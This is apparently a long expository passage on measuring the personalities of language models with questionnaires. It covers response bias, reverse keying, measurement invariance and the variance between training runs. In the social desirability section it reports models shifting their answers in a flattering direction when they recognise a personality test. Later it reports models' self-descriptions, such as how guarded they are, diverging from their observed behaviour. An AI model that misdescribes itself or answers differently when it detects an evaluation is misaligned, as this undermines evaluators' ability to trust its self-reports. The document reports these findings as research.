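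Liu and colleagues found at least one tendency that stayed stable when post-training was repeated with different seeds. They ran five kinds of post-training on three models with three seeds each, varying the political balance of the training examples. The overall pattern was the same across all three seeds, with the models exaggerating an imbalance in the data. The standard deviation between seeds in their agreement score typically ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method. The training data addressed the political preference directly, which was not the case for the polite phrase.

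A trait is also broader than a single habit. If a trait score averaged ten habits, each varying between runs with a standard deviation of 0.19, as disclosure did, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.06 if the habits varied independently and 0.19 if they all varied together. Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy trained on one subject spread to others in a regular way, which suggests that habits can vary together. But they trained the sycophancy deliberately, and it is unknown whether habits that vary by chance also vary together.

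## What a questionnaire score from one model contains

A model's questionnaire score reflects both the trait being measured and response bias, the model's tendency to favour one end of the scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two in 56 models and found that most of the variation between the models was bias.

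### A formula for one answer

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of a few parts:

answer = m + k·(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The key k is +1 for a normal (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The model's true trait score is θ, and b is its response bias, which is positive if the model tends to choose high numbers and negative if it tends to choose low ones.

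Suppose a model has an extraversion of 3.6 and a bias of +0.4. On forward-keyed items it answers 4.0 on average. On reverse-keyed items the trait alone would give 2.4, and the bias raises this to 2.8. The trait pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both upwards. With many items the noise averages out, which leaves

forward mean: F = θ + b

reverse mean: R = 2m − θ + b

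Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

In the example, F is 4.0 and R is 2.8, so the formulas return 3.6 for the trait and 0.4 for the bias.

Most studies report only the ordinary trait score. Ordinary scoring flips each reverse-keyed answer, which turns R into 2m − R = θ − b. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is

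(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)·b

The score on a scale with only forward-keyed items therefore includes the whole bias, while the bias cancels out if equal numbers of items are forward-keyed and reverse-keyed. Many questionnaires fall in between. On the Big Five Inventory, two of the ten openness items are reverse-keyed, as are three of the eight extraversion items and four of the nine agreeableness items. A bias of +0.5 would add 0.30 to openness, about 0.13 to extraversion and about 0.06 to agreeableness, changing the shape of the profile as well as its level.

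### False divergence and false convergence

Response bias can make two runs look different when their traits are the same, or alike when their traits differ. Here is an invented example of each for models A and B:

| | True trait | Bias | Score, all items forward | Score, all items reverse | Score, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False divergence: A | 3.6 | +0.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| False divergence: B | 3.6 | −0.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
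| False convergence: A | 3.2 | +0.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| False convergence: B | 3.8 | −0.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

In the first pair, A appears more extraverted on forward-keyed items, but B does on reverse-keyed items. In the second pair, the forward-keyed items do not reveal the real difference of 0.6. The balanced scale gives the right answer for both pairs.

However, balanced keying can hide differences in response bias. A model that answers 4 to every item and one that answers 2 to every item both score a neutral 3.0 on every trait, so their profiles match perfectly despite biases of +1 and −1. Researchers can detect this difference by reporting the bias alongside the trait scores.

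The formulas can also be inaccurate near the ends of the scale. A model with a trait of 4.8 and a bias of +0.5 would need to average 5.3 on forward-keyed items, but it can't go above 5. Its mean on reverse-keyed items is 1.7, so the formulas give a trait of 4.65 and a bias of 0.35, both too low. This could affect agreeableness in particular, because many assistants score near the top.

Unanswered items can also unbalance a scale. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models and got no usable answer to 13% of the items, even after up to five attempts each. The figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 38%. They averaged the remaining answers, as many researchers would. If a balanced ten-item scale loses three of its reverse-keyed items this way, only two of the remaining seven are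 reverse-keyed, and a bias of +0.5 per answer adds 0.21 to the score.

### How much of the variation is bias

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 46 open and 10 proprietary models, putting each item in a fresh conversation. They compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

They then correlated F with R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise together. Writing σ_θ² for the variance of the trait and σ_b² for the variance of the bias, and assuming that the two are independent and that noise is negligible, the correlation is

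ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Bias therefore accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. Among people, ρ ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 across the five traits, which gives a bias share of 9–16%. Among the models, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, which gives a share of 81–90%. Excluding the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items lowers the models' share only to about 78–87%.

Bias can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Psychologists often judge a scale by whether its items agree with one another. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items n and the average correlation r between them:

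α = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

The items agree if they all reflect the same trait, but on an all-forward scale they also agree if they all reflect the same bias. For a long scale, the formula for one answer implies that

r ≈ (σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)²·σ_b²) / (σ_θ² + σ_b² + noise variance)

Suppose the trait has a variance of 0.1, the bias 0.6 and the noise 0.3. Then r is 0.7 if every item is forward-keyed and about 0.1 if the scale is balanced, even though the models and their traits are the same in both cases.

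Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 scales and tasks, five for the Big Five and 24 for risk-taking. Some of the risk measures were choices between gambles, where reversing the key means swapping the labels of the safe and risky options. For the models, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and r was −0.95. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, r averaged 0.61 and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good to excellent. On balanced scales, r fell to about zero. For people answering the same scales, the correlation was only −0.41, and their answers still agreed on balanced scales. The models' correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 when the researchers kept earlier items in the conversation, reversed the order of the options or read the answer from the model's probabilities.

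The researchers do not know where the bias comes from. Some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so it isn't simply a habit of agreeing. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work that also found no consistent pattern of agreement. Each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction, especially within one questionnaire, so it isn't random noise either.

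More capable models had less of this bias. Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They ran every model at temperature zero, where it always gives its most likely answer, so their results don't show the effect of sampling. They tested no base models, so they can't tell whether the bias begins in pretraining. The ten proprietary models, which they tested in April and May 2026, are too few for firm conclusions. Their formula also leaves out other response habits, such as preferring the middle of the scale.

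A more important limit for A and B is that none of the 56 models is a rerun of another with a new seed. The models differ in developer, size or version, so the 81–90% applies to differences between recipes. The share for runs of one recipe could be higher or lower.

### Noise within one model

The noise term in the formula stands for measurement error. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, using the PERSIST test framework to collect over two million answers from 25 open models. They gave each model the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of darker traits in 250 random orders. They asked the items one by one in a single conversation, at temperature zero, so a model's answer to an item could vary only with the items that came before it.

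Even for models with over 400 billion parameters, the answers to a single item had a standard deviation above 0.3. The effect on a trait score depends on whether the items move together. If they vary independently, the standard deviation is about 0.11 for the average of eight extraversion items and 0.15 for the difference between single tests of A and B. If a given order raises or lowers all eight items at once, these figures become 0.3 and 0.42. A gap of 0.4 between A and B would therefore be convincing only if the items vary independently, since it is about one standard deviation if they move together.

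Putting each item in a fresh conversation removes the effect of order, but not of wording. Tosato and colleagues wrote 100 versions of every item and compared tests with and without the earlier conversation. Keeping the conversation made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. They also replaced items that only suit people, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but answers to the new questionnaire varied about as much.

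In most cases, models answered less consistently when they reasoned before choosing a number, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models varied more the more they reasoned. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and so reaches a different answer. The GPT-OSS models also assigned a higher probability to the number they chose, so a model's confidence in an answer poorly predicts whether it will give that answer again.

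Larger models were more consistent overall, but they also gave more extreme scores. As the researchers point out, answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary, so some of the added consistency may not reflect a more stable personality.

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, had similar numbers but drew the more favourable conclusion that GPT-3.5 answers the Big Five Inventory consistently enough for the test to be reliable. They gave the model the test in 2,500 ways, combining five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders. The trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. They also tested the model every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 and found no significant change, even though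 OpenAI updated it during that time.

Their conclusion depends on comparing GPT-3.5's variation with the differences between people. GPT-3.5 does vary less than a group of people, but two training runs of one recipe probably differ far less than two people do. For A and B, a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 is as large as the gap we want to explain. Averaging over 25 independently chosen settings would reduce a standard deviation of 0.35 to 0.07. Using the same settings for both models would also help, because any effect a setting has on both cancels out in the comparison.

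In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 small models play five personas and varied the wording of each part of the prompt. In most models, changing the task instruction or the symbols for the answer options changed the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. For many items, changes that should make no difference had more effect than switching personas.

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of the options on two standard Big Five questionnaires. Averaged over eight models, 62% of the answers changed. We would expect this from a model that tends to pick a particular label or position. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as whether someone who walks to clear their mind should invite friends along. Changing the order of the options on these questions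 changed 34% of the answers. Part of the difference may come from the format, since a five-point scale offers more ways to give a different answer.

### Social desirability

Balanced keying does not remove social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. To appear agreeable, a model has to agree with "I like to help" and disagree with "I insult people", which is also how a model that really is agreeable would answer. If the bias has size d, the trait formula returns θ + d for the four desirable traits and θ − d for neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues therefore count social desirability as part of the trait and not as response bias.

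Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a way to make the effect visible. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. A single item could come from anywhere, but a batch of 20 is easy to recognise as a personality test. These are GPT-4's scores:

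| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as giving it five items at once, which supports the view that recognising the test causes the shift.

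The average shift was 0.76 points on a version with only forward-keyed items and 0.37 points on a version with only reverse-keyed items. If a tendency to agree with items were the only cause, the shift would have changed direction on the reverse-keyed version. Averaging the two versions, as a balanced scale does, still leaves a shift of about 0.57 points.

A shared d shifts every run by the same amount, so the gaps between runs stay the same unless scores reach the scale's maximum of 5. Suppose run A's agreeableness is 3.8, run B's is 4.6, and d is 0.8 for both. A then scores 4.6 and B scores 5, which shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.4. If d were 1.2 or more, both would score 5 and appear to have converged. Social desirability can also make two runs look more different than they are, if only one gives flattering answers when it recognises a test.

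This effect may partly explain why several sets of models have similar profiles. *AI Psychometrics* called the Big Five profiles of six English-language models "surprisingly homogeneous". In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each took the Big Five Inventory 20 times. Both averaged 4.27 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people, and their averages were within 0.15 of each other on every trait except conscientiousness. OpenAI may have given both models the same agreeable character, or both may describe themselves in the same flattering way. Only their behaviour outside the questionnaire could show which explanation is right. If they also behave agreeably, the high score is accurate, whatever produced it.

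A different question format can reduce socially desirable responding. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, paired statements about different traits that were about equally flattering, and asked which described the respondent better. Nine models played 50 personas with known profiles, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress shifted scores significantly towards the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

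The pairs recovered the personas' intended profiles somewhat less accurately, perhaps partly because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. The experiment also measures only how well the format resists faking on request, not how far an assistant describes itself too favorably without being asked to.

### What survives the critique

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, provides the strongest evidence that these tests can work. The study gave each of 18 models 1,250 versions of the 300-item questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues used. The versions combined 50 short biographies, with details such as a liking for remodelling homes, with different instructions and response formats. For the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned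 version of PaLM, the reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For the base PaLM model of the same size, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

Response bias can't easily explain the high figures, because this questionnaire is nearly balanced and bias alone would give an alpha near zero. Flan-PaLM must have been responding to the content of the items. The researchers also prompted models to show each trait at different levels and to write social media posts. The questionnaire scores correlated with the personality in the posts at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

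The two groups of researchers measured different things, so both can be right. The *Nature Machine Intelligence* study tested whether questionnaire items consistently distinguish the many characters that one model plays. Meyer and colleagues tested whether items consistently distinguish 56 models that were not assigned a character. An actor can convincingly play both a shy person and an outgoing one without showing us which the actor is. In the same way, the first study shows that a questionnaire can detect a personality imposed by a prompt, but not that it can detect the smaller differences between two assistants in their default state.

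Shao and colleagues tested models without personas and got reproducible results. A classifier that used only a model's item answers could tell which of nine models had taken the test about 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. It still did well when the researchers trained it on answers in one language and tested it on answers in the other. These models have stable ways of answering, but a stable response bias would identify a model just as well as a stable trait would, and Shao and colleagues did not separate the two.

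The critique does not show that models lack personality traits. Even among the 56 models, 10–19% of the variance came from the trait part of the answers, although social desirability may account for some of that. A researcher can isolate this part with balanced items if the items relate to the trait in the same way in both models. An ordinary score or a high alpha on a mostly forward-keyed scale is much harder to interpret.

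To tell how much personality depends on the seed, we also need to know whether runs of one recipe share a response bias. The experiment on reasoning in Greek suggests that they may not, since a new seed there seemed to make a model answer "unknown" more often. Suppose we train one model from each of many recipes, and their true trait scores have a variance of 0.06, half from the recipe and half from the seed. The ratio of run variance to total variance is then 0.5. Suppose the models also have a response bias with a variance of 0.34, which is 85% of the new total, as among the 56 models. If runs of one recipe share their bias, the ratio on an all-forward scale falls to 0.03/0.40, or about 0.08, and the recipe seems to determine personality almost completely. If the bias depends only on the seed, the ratio rises to 0.37/0.40, or about 0.93, and personality seems to depend almost entirely on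 the seed.

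## Whether scores from two models can be compared

The formula for one answer assumed that a model's response bias is the same on every item. Balanced keying removes such a bias, but not one that affects a single item. Suppose an extraversion scale includes "I enjoy parties". Run A answers this as a question about liking company and agrees. Run B answers it as a claim to have been at parties and, being a language model, disagrees. B gets a lower score, even if A and B are equally sociable in conversation.

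A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the trait in the same way for everyone who takes it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the idea with an equation for the answer to item i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the trait, measured as a distance from the average. The intercept αᵢ is the answer of a respondent with an average level of the trait, the loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and εᵢ is noise. The test is invariant if two respondents with the same ξ have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to.

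### How one item creates a false difference

Suppose A and B both have a trait of 0.5 and a loading of 0.8 on every item, which adds 0.4 to each answer. They differ only in their intercept for the item about parties:

| Item | A's intercept | B's intercept | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy meeting new people. | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| I am usually the first to start a conversation. | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
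| I like talking things over. | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| I enjoy parties. | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Trait score | | | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The traits are identical, but the scores differ by 0.4. On a ten-item scale, the same fault would produce a gap of 0.16.

Unequal loadings cause an error that depends on the trait level. If B's loadings were all 0.4 and the intercepts were equal, A and B would score the same at ξ = 0, but B would score 0.4 lower at ξ = 1.

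Psychologists test for invariance in steps, requiring more to be equal each time:

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The broad structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait varies with other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |
| Residual | Also the noise variances | The spread of raw scores |

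Comparing A's score with B's requires scalar invariance. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) found it between people who answered in English and people who answered in Chinese. The comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how well each level fits the answers and equals 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.974 at the configural level, 0.971 at the metric level and 0.964 at the scalar level. These falls were small enough that the researchers considered it reasonable to compare the two groups' averages. Both were smaller than 0.01, the limit that *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) applies in a similar test.

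Some researchers think requiring full invariance is too strict. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, points out that a well-known index of human values is not fully invariant across countries, and that the index's creator rejects strict versions of the requirement. Small violations matter little when the groups differ a lot. But two models that differ only in their random seed may have very similar traits, and then the error from a violation in one item can be as large as the difference in the trait.

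### What fails between people and models

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested whether Big Five questionnaires work the same way in people and in three chat models. They first compared the models' answers to a 50-item questionnaire with those of about a million people. They measured "agree bias" as the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items after flipping their scores, which equals twice the bias b in the formula for one answer. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was high but within the human range, above 89% of people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, so they often agreed with opposite statements.

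They then had each model answer the 60-item BFI-2 questionnaire as 100 different personas, and looked at which answers rose and fell together. People's answers form five blocks, one for each trait, with reverse-keyed items moving in the opposite direction. None of the models reproduced this structure. The table shows the results when the models answered all the items in one conversation:

| | Cronbach's alpha | Fit of the five-trait model (CFI) |
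|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit, so its answers to different items correlate for some reason other than the five traits. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.95, and people also fall well short of that (their figure comes from the 50-item questionnaire). The contrast between people and models is clearer in a more detailed analysis that split each trait into three parts. The fit for people rose to 0.90, and earlier work had brought it close to the usual standard by also allowing for a tendency to agree. The researchers could not estimate that last version from the models' answers. They did not compare loadings and intercepts because the structure had already failed within each model.

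In the 2026 paper by Sühr and colleagues, the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 among 470 people but 0.25 across 100 repeated tests of GPT-4. The squared loading is the share of variance in answers to the item that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and 6% for GPT-4.

This does not establish that the item works differently in GPT-4, because these are standardised loadings, which also depend on how much the respondents differ in the trait:

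standardised loading = λ·σ_ξ / √(λ²·σ_ξ² + σ_ε²)

The 470 people differed in open-mindedness, but the 100 tests all came from one model. If the trait's variance among those tests were an eighth of its variance among the people, with the same λ and noise, the standardised loading would fall from 0.60 to 0.26.

Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and they list the choice between individual and population as an open problem. In a study of seeds, it is natural to treat each run as an individual that the random seed draws from a population defined by the training recipe.

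### Whether sibling runs are more likely to pass

Sühr and colleagues also warn that a test may not be invariant between two language models, since developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. This reason doesn't apply to A and B, which share their data and architecture. *PolyPythias* found that models from different seeds represent linguistic information similarly. The same statements will therefore probably measure sociability in both A and B, and the test should pass the configural and metric levels more easily for them than for a person and a model.

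Equal intercepts are less certain. Post-training seldom rewards one reading of "I enjoy parties" over another, so the seed may determine which reading a model learns. Shao and colleagues found that even closely related models can differ in whether they treat an item as applying to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no usable answer to 17% of items, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Across all nine models, the figure was 27% for emotional stability and 25% for extraversion, but below 4% for social dominance. Models seem to differ most in how they interpret items about feelings and social life. However, the two Gemini models are not reruns of one training recipe, and nobody appears to have tested whether such reruns have equal intercepts.

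A and B could pass when compared with each other even if both fail when compared with people. Their scores would then be comparable with each other, although "extraversion" might be the wrong name for what they measure.

### Checks that work with few runs

The usual test of invariance is factor analysis, which infers the loadings from how answers vary together across respondents. Ten runs are far too few respondents for this. A five-trait model of a 60-item questionnaire has 130 quantities to estimate (60 loadings, 60 noise variances and 10 correlations between traits), while ten runs can differ in at most nine independent directions. If two items correlate at 0.5 across ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation is −0.19 to 0.86.

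Even with 25 models, the factors found can depend on which models are included. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found five factors in the models' answers to 240 items. Four changed little when any one developer's models were left out, but the fifth changed substantially without OpenAI's four models.

More answers from each run allow several other checks. The simplest is to ask both runs each item many times, in several wordings, and compare the averages item by item. If A really is more extraverted and the loadings are equal, A's answers should be higher by about 0.4 on every item. In the example with parties, three items show no difference and one shows a difference of 1.6. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 and vary independently, 50 answers per item from each run give each difference a standard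 error of 0.1, small enough to tell the two patterns apart.

Educational testers use the term "differential item functioning" for this kind of item-level difference. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for it in knowledge and mathematics tests taken by language models. After correcting for overall difficulty, an average of 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the general-knowledge questions functioned significantly differently in another language than in English. The study compared languages rather than training runs, but it shows that these differences can be common even when every question has a right answer.

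An item-by-item comparison can't detect a fault that affects all items in proportion to their loadings. Raising ξ by c has exactly the same effect on the answers as raising each item's intercept by λᵢ·c. A run that gives more flattering answers on every item would therefore look like a run with a different level of the trait.

A second check is to repeat the comparison on a parallel form, a different set of items for the same trait. A real gap between models A and B should reappear. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, reworded tests of sexism, racism and morality and gave both versions to 17 models. Most of the models were about as consistent across the two versions as people were. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, one model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

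Changing the question format can disrupt comparisons even more than rewording the questions. Contreras wrote ordinary rating items and multiple-choice scenarios for the same behaviours, and the 25 models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A gap between A and B that remains after rewording may still disappear when the researcher replaces ratings with scenarios.

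The third check is whether the same items correlate with each other within each run. A researcher gives A and B the questionnaire under the same 200 prompts, each setting a different persona or situation, and estimates the loadings separately for each run. If two items correlate at 0.5 across 200 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval is 0.39 to 0.60, which is narrow enough to detect a large difference between A and B.

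Item scores may also correlate because the model recognises what the items measure. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote the items of the Big Five Inventory to make the traits less obvious. For instance, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The five traits explained 49% of the variation between item scores with the original items but 24% with the rewritten ones, and the share fell in all eight models. Matching loadings in A and B could therefore mean only that both recognise the same trait words.

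### Whether the score predicts conduct

A questionnaire alone can't separate a trait from a general style of self-description, so researchers also have to observe how models behave. Contreras built his questionnaire for this purpose. Earlier studies had found that models' Big Five scores poorly predict what they do, but this could have been because human traits don't suit models. He therefore wrote items about behaviours known to differ between models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and gave each item to each model 30 times.

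The answers formed five factors, all with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three language models judged all of them, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table shows how the models' scores correlate with the people's ratings, and how the judges' ratings do:

| Factor | Questionnaire and people | Judges and people |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
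| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched those ratings. Guardedness is the most telling result because people rated it more reliably than any other factor. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models, the confidence interval for its correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The ratings covered behaviour on only 20 prompts, so a broader sample might give somewhat higher correlations.

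Song and colleagues reached a similar result without raters. They used 520 prewritten replies to 104 real queries. Earlier research had linked these replies to traits by asking 681 people how closely each one matched their own thinking. A model's score for a trait depends on the probability the model assigns to the replies linked to that trait. The researchers then ranked the five traits within each model. The rankings from a long and a short Big Five questionnaire correlated at 0.77 on average, but their correlations with the ranking from the replies were only 0.26 and 0.11. A ranking of five traits is a coarse measure, and a model might never write the prewritten replies itself. But the two methods are not simply unrelated, because people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with.

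A model that scores lower on a trait can even show more of it in its behavior. Jung and colleagues found that models with lower scores for sexism tended to use more gender-stereotyped language in reference letters.

The gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour seems to depend on the behaviour and the questions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers to specific questions predicted their behaviour in the same session about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) changed models' internal activity directly. Changes derived from a model's own choices affected its behaviour 13.5 times as much as its self-reports, while changes derived from Big Five profiles affected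 its behaviour 0.06 times as much as its self-reports. This suggests that self-reports and behaviour depend on partly separate processes.

If this also holds for models trained with the same recipe, A and B could have equal scores and still treat users differently. But these studies compared models from different recipes, whose developers may have trained them to describe themselves differently. Models from one recipe share that training, so the remaining differences in their scores might predict conduct better, or might be mostly noise.

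### Profiles of different developers' models

Models from different developers have much in common. Across seven questionnaires, the nine models that Shao and colleagues tested generally scored high on openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness and fairness, and low on dominance and sadistic impulses. Each model also differed from this pattern in its own way. For example, Kimi-K2 scored highest on dominance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on respect for authority. A classifier identified which model had answered about 84% of the time when it used both the answers and the pattern of unanswered items, and up to 78% of the time when trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones.

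The shared pattern may partly depend on the test. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian and found high neuroticism, the opposite of high emotional stability, in almost all the models. The two studies used different models, questionnaires and prompts, so it is unclear which difference led to the opposite result.

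Differences between developers are much easier to detect in ordinary writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to name the model that wrote a text:

| Models | Chance | Accuracy | From chance (0%) to perfect (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers' chat models | 20% | 97.1% | 96% |
| Four developers' base models | 25% | 87.3% | 83% |
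| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 25% | 59.8% | 46% |

The three seeds that Suzuki and colleagues compared reached 19% on the same scale, although their models and classifier were different. Shuffling the words barely reduced the accuracy, so much of the signal comes from word choice, which may differ between models even if their personalities don't.

Choices between values are closer to character. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In more than 70,000 cases, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Claude models more often put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. Claude models also did most of the scoring, which may have affected these results. The models disagreed most where OpenAI's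 published guidelines were ambiguous or contradictory, but all of them refused more often when a request involved child grooming. We would expect this if training produces similar behaviour where its goals are clear and leaves other behaviour open to vary.

Assistants could share a profile because their developers train on much of the same web text, use similar methods and have similar ideas of a good assistant. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that the profile is an attractor, meaning one that models tend to return to after a disturbance. Some developers also train on the output of each other's models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the three models that were best at naming a text's author attributed almost every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits public reports that developers have trained models on Claude's output.

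The similarity between models from different developers puts a rough upper limit on the run variance. If we take one model from each recipe, the variance of their true scores is the recipe variance plus the average run variance. If that total were 0.04 for agreeableness, the average run variance could be at most 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2. This limit applies to true scores, which flattering self-descriptions can make look more alike than they are. It also assumes that companies release a typical run. A company that trains several candidates and releases the most agreeable one would hide some of the variation between its runs.

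## Estimating the variance between runs

Comparing different developers' models gives only a rough upper limit on the variance between runs. To estimate that variance directly, a researcher has to train a model several times with the same recipe, give every run the same questionnaire, calculate the variance in the scores, and subtract the variance expected from measurement error alone.

### The crossed model

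In a crossed design, every run answers every item, usually several times. We can then write each score as a sum:

score = mean + item + run + run × item + residual

The score is the answer after flipping the reverse-keyed items, so a high score always points to a high level of the trait. For runs of one recipe, the terms have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Mean | The recipe's average level of the trait |
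| Item | How much higher or lower the runs in general score on this item |
| Run | How far this run's trait level is from the recipe's average |
| Run × item | This run's own way of reading this item |
| Residual | Chance variation between repeats of the same item |

Suppose the recipe's runs average 3.6 for extraversion overall and 0.2 higher on the item "I enjoy meeting new people". Run A scores 0.1 higher on extraversion than the average run, but its interpretation of this item lowers its score by 0.3. Chance adds 0.4 on this occasion, so A's answer is 4.

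Each term after the mean has a variance, which statisticians call a variance component. The component for runs is the run variance. The item component does not affect comparisons between runs, because they all answer the same items. The last two components do add error, but averaging reduces it. With I items and J repeats of each,

variance of the runs' average scores = run variance + (run × item variance)/I + (residual variance)/(I × J)

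Repeating the same items more times reduces only the last term. If A reads an item oddly, it will probably do so again, so the researcher needs more items to average this out.

### Generalisability theory

This way of analysing a test comes from generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Older test theory divides a score into a true part and a single error term. Generalisability theory divides the error by source, such as the items or the raters (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*). Each source is called a facet.

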